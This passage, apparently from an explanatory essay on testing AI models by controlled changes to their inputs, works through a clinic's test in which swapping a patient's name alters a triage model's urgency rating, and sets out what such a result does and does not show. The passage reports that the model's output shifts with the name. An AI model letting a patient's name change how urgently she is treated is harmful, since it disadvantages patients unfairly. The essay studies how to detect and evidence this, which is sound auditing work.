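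0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.15 ± 0.07

The clinic can therefore say that changing the name changes the output for this message and this version of the model. It can say this without ranking the words or knowing how the model processes names. A real patient could send either message, so damaged text isn't a concern. And because a patient's name shouldn't affect how soon a nurse calls her, the result is a reason to act even if nobody finds out what happened inside the model.

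This result doesn't show that the model disadvantages Muslim women in general, which would take many names and messages to establish. It also doesn't show whether the model reacted to the patient's religion, her likely first language or something else it associates with the name. If the clinic tried 50 pairs of names and reported only this one, the result could be a fluke, so the clinic should choose the names in advance or repeat the test on new messages.

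Finding no difference would prove less, because the name might still have a small effect, or one that appears only when the patient also writes in broken English.

Other claims of this kind can help. The lender can show that correcting a phone record changes its decision. The nurse can learn that the model still answers "urgent" after the symptom in its stated reason is removed. An engineer can show that a model gives a different safety margin when the same load is given in different units. Each claim is about a change that somebody actually made, and anyone with the same prompt and the same version of the model can repeat the test.
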